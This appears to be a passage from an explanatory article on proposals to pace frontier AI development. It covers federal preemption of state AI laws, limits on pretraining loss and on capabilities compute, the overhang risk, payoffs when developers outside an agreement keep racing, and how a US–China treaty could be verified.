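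On the same day, according to Lotz, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. The heads of two rival companies were therefore both asking for limits, though they had not agreed on what the limits should be.

A new federal law could also weaken existing state laws. Amodei wants it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let federal law override state law on the specific safety functions the federal law covers, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic would allow this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Without that condition, a company that dislikes SB 53 could support a weaker federal law just to get rid of it.

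### How a longer slowdown would work

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on loss, under which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, but they consider it less effective than other measures.

A limit on loss alone would not prevent developers from producing an AI that outperforms human researchers, because later stages of training may already be enough to do so. Such systems could then replace the researchers and design even better systems.

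The other problem is an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. Suppose better methods double each year what a company can achieve with the same computers. After a two-year limit on new models, the company could train one as if it had four times as many computers. If someone stole or leaked the methods, a less careful developer could use them first. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. They still think a temporary limit is worthwhile, because the extra time for safety work may outweigh the danger of a faster start later.

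Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say such a rule should substantially slow progress, still work when companies relabel their projects, and be simple enough that reasonable experts usually agree on what counts. They would count unclear cases as capabilities work. Companies could use the rest of their computing power for safety research or to serve customers.

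This rule would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company could not avoid it by switching between them. The amount of computing a company uses is also easier to measure than the danger of a model. But training a product to write better software may also make it better at AI research, so companies would have a reason to label research as product development. Westover and Sheffield suggest removing the exemptions for products and safety work if they prove too hard to police. Doing so would simplify the rule, but it could discourage the safety research that the slowdown is supposed to make time for.

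The plans differ partly because they are based on different estimates of how long alignment will take. If it takes a few more months, a waiting period and better tests may be enough. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, companies need rules that can survive several changes of government and many new competitors. A longer slowdown also gives anyone who cheats more time to get ahead.

### Developers outside the agreement, and China

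Two developers that pace can still lose to a third that doesn't. In the first example, suppose an outsider has a 25% chance of overtaking both while they pace, leaving them with 0. The average payoff from honest pacing falls from 4 to 3. If cheating would keep a developer ahead of the outsider, the required chance of catching a cheat doubles from one-third to two-thirds. If the chance of being overtaken is above 50%, the two would do better to race than to pace.

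The White House accord covers six companies and leaves out some American developers, including Amazon and Thinking Machines, although Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the July statement. Even the companies that support a slower pace are acting differently from one another. Constantin reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before using new models in self-improvement research. A federal law could bind all of these companies, which is its main advantage over a pact between the leaders.

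No American law can bind Chinese developers, which is why the July statement and Amodei's September plan both call for international coordination. So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but not on any limit on AI development.

Arms control offers a partial model. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. A treaty that limited only pretraining loss could have the same weakness, since its signatories could turn to reinforcement learning instead.

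A limit on loss would also be harder to verify than a limit on launchers. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A treaty on the number or size of data centres would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict harmless uses of AI. To verify a limit on loss, each government would have to let foreign inspectors test its companies' most valuable models, or both governments would have to accept a way of testing the models that kept them secret.
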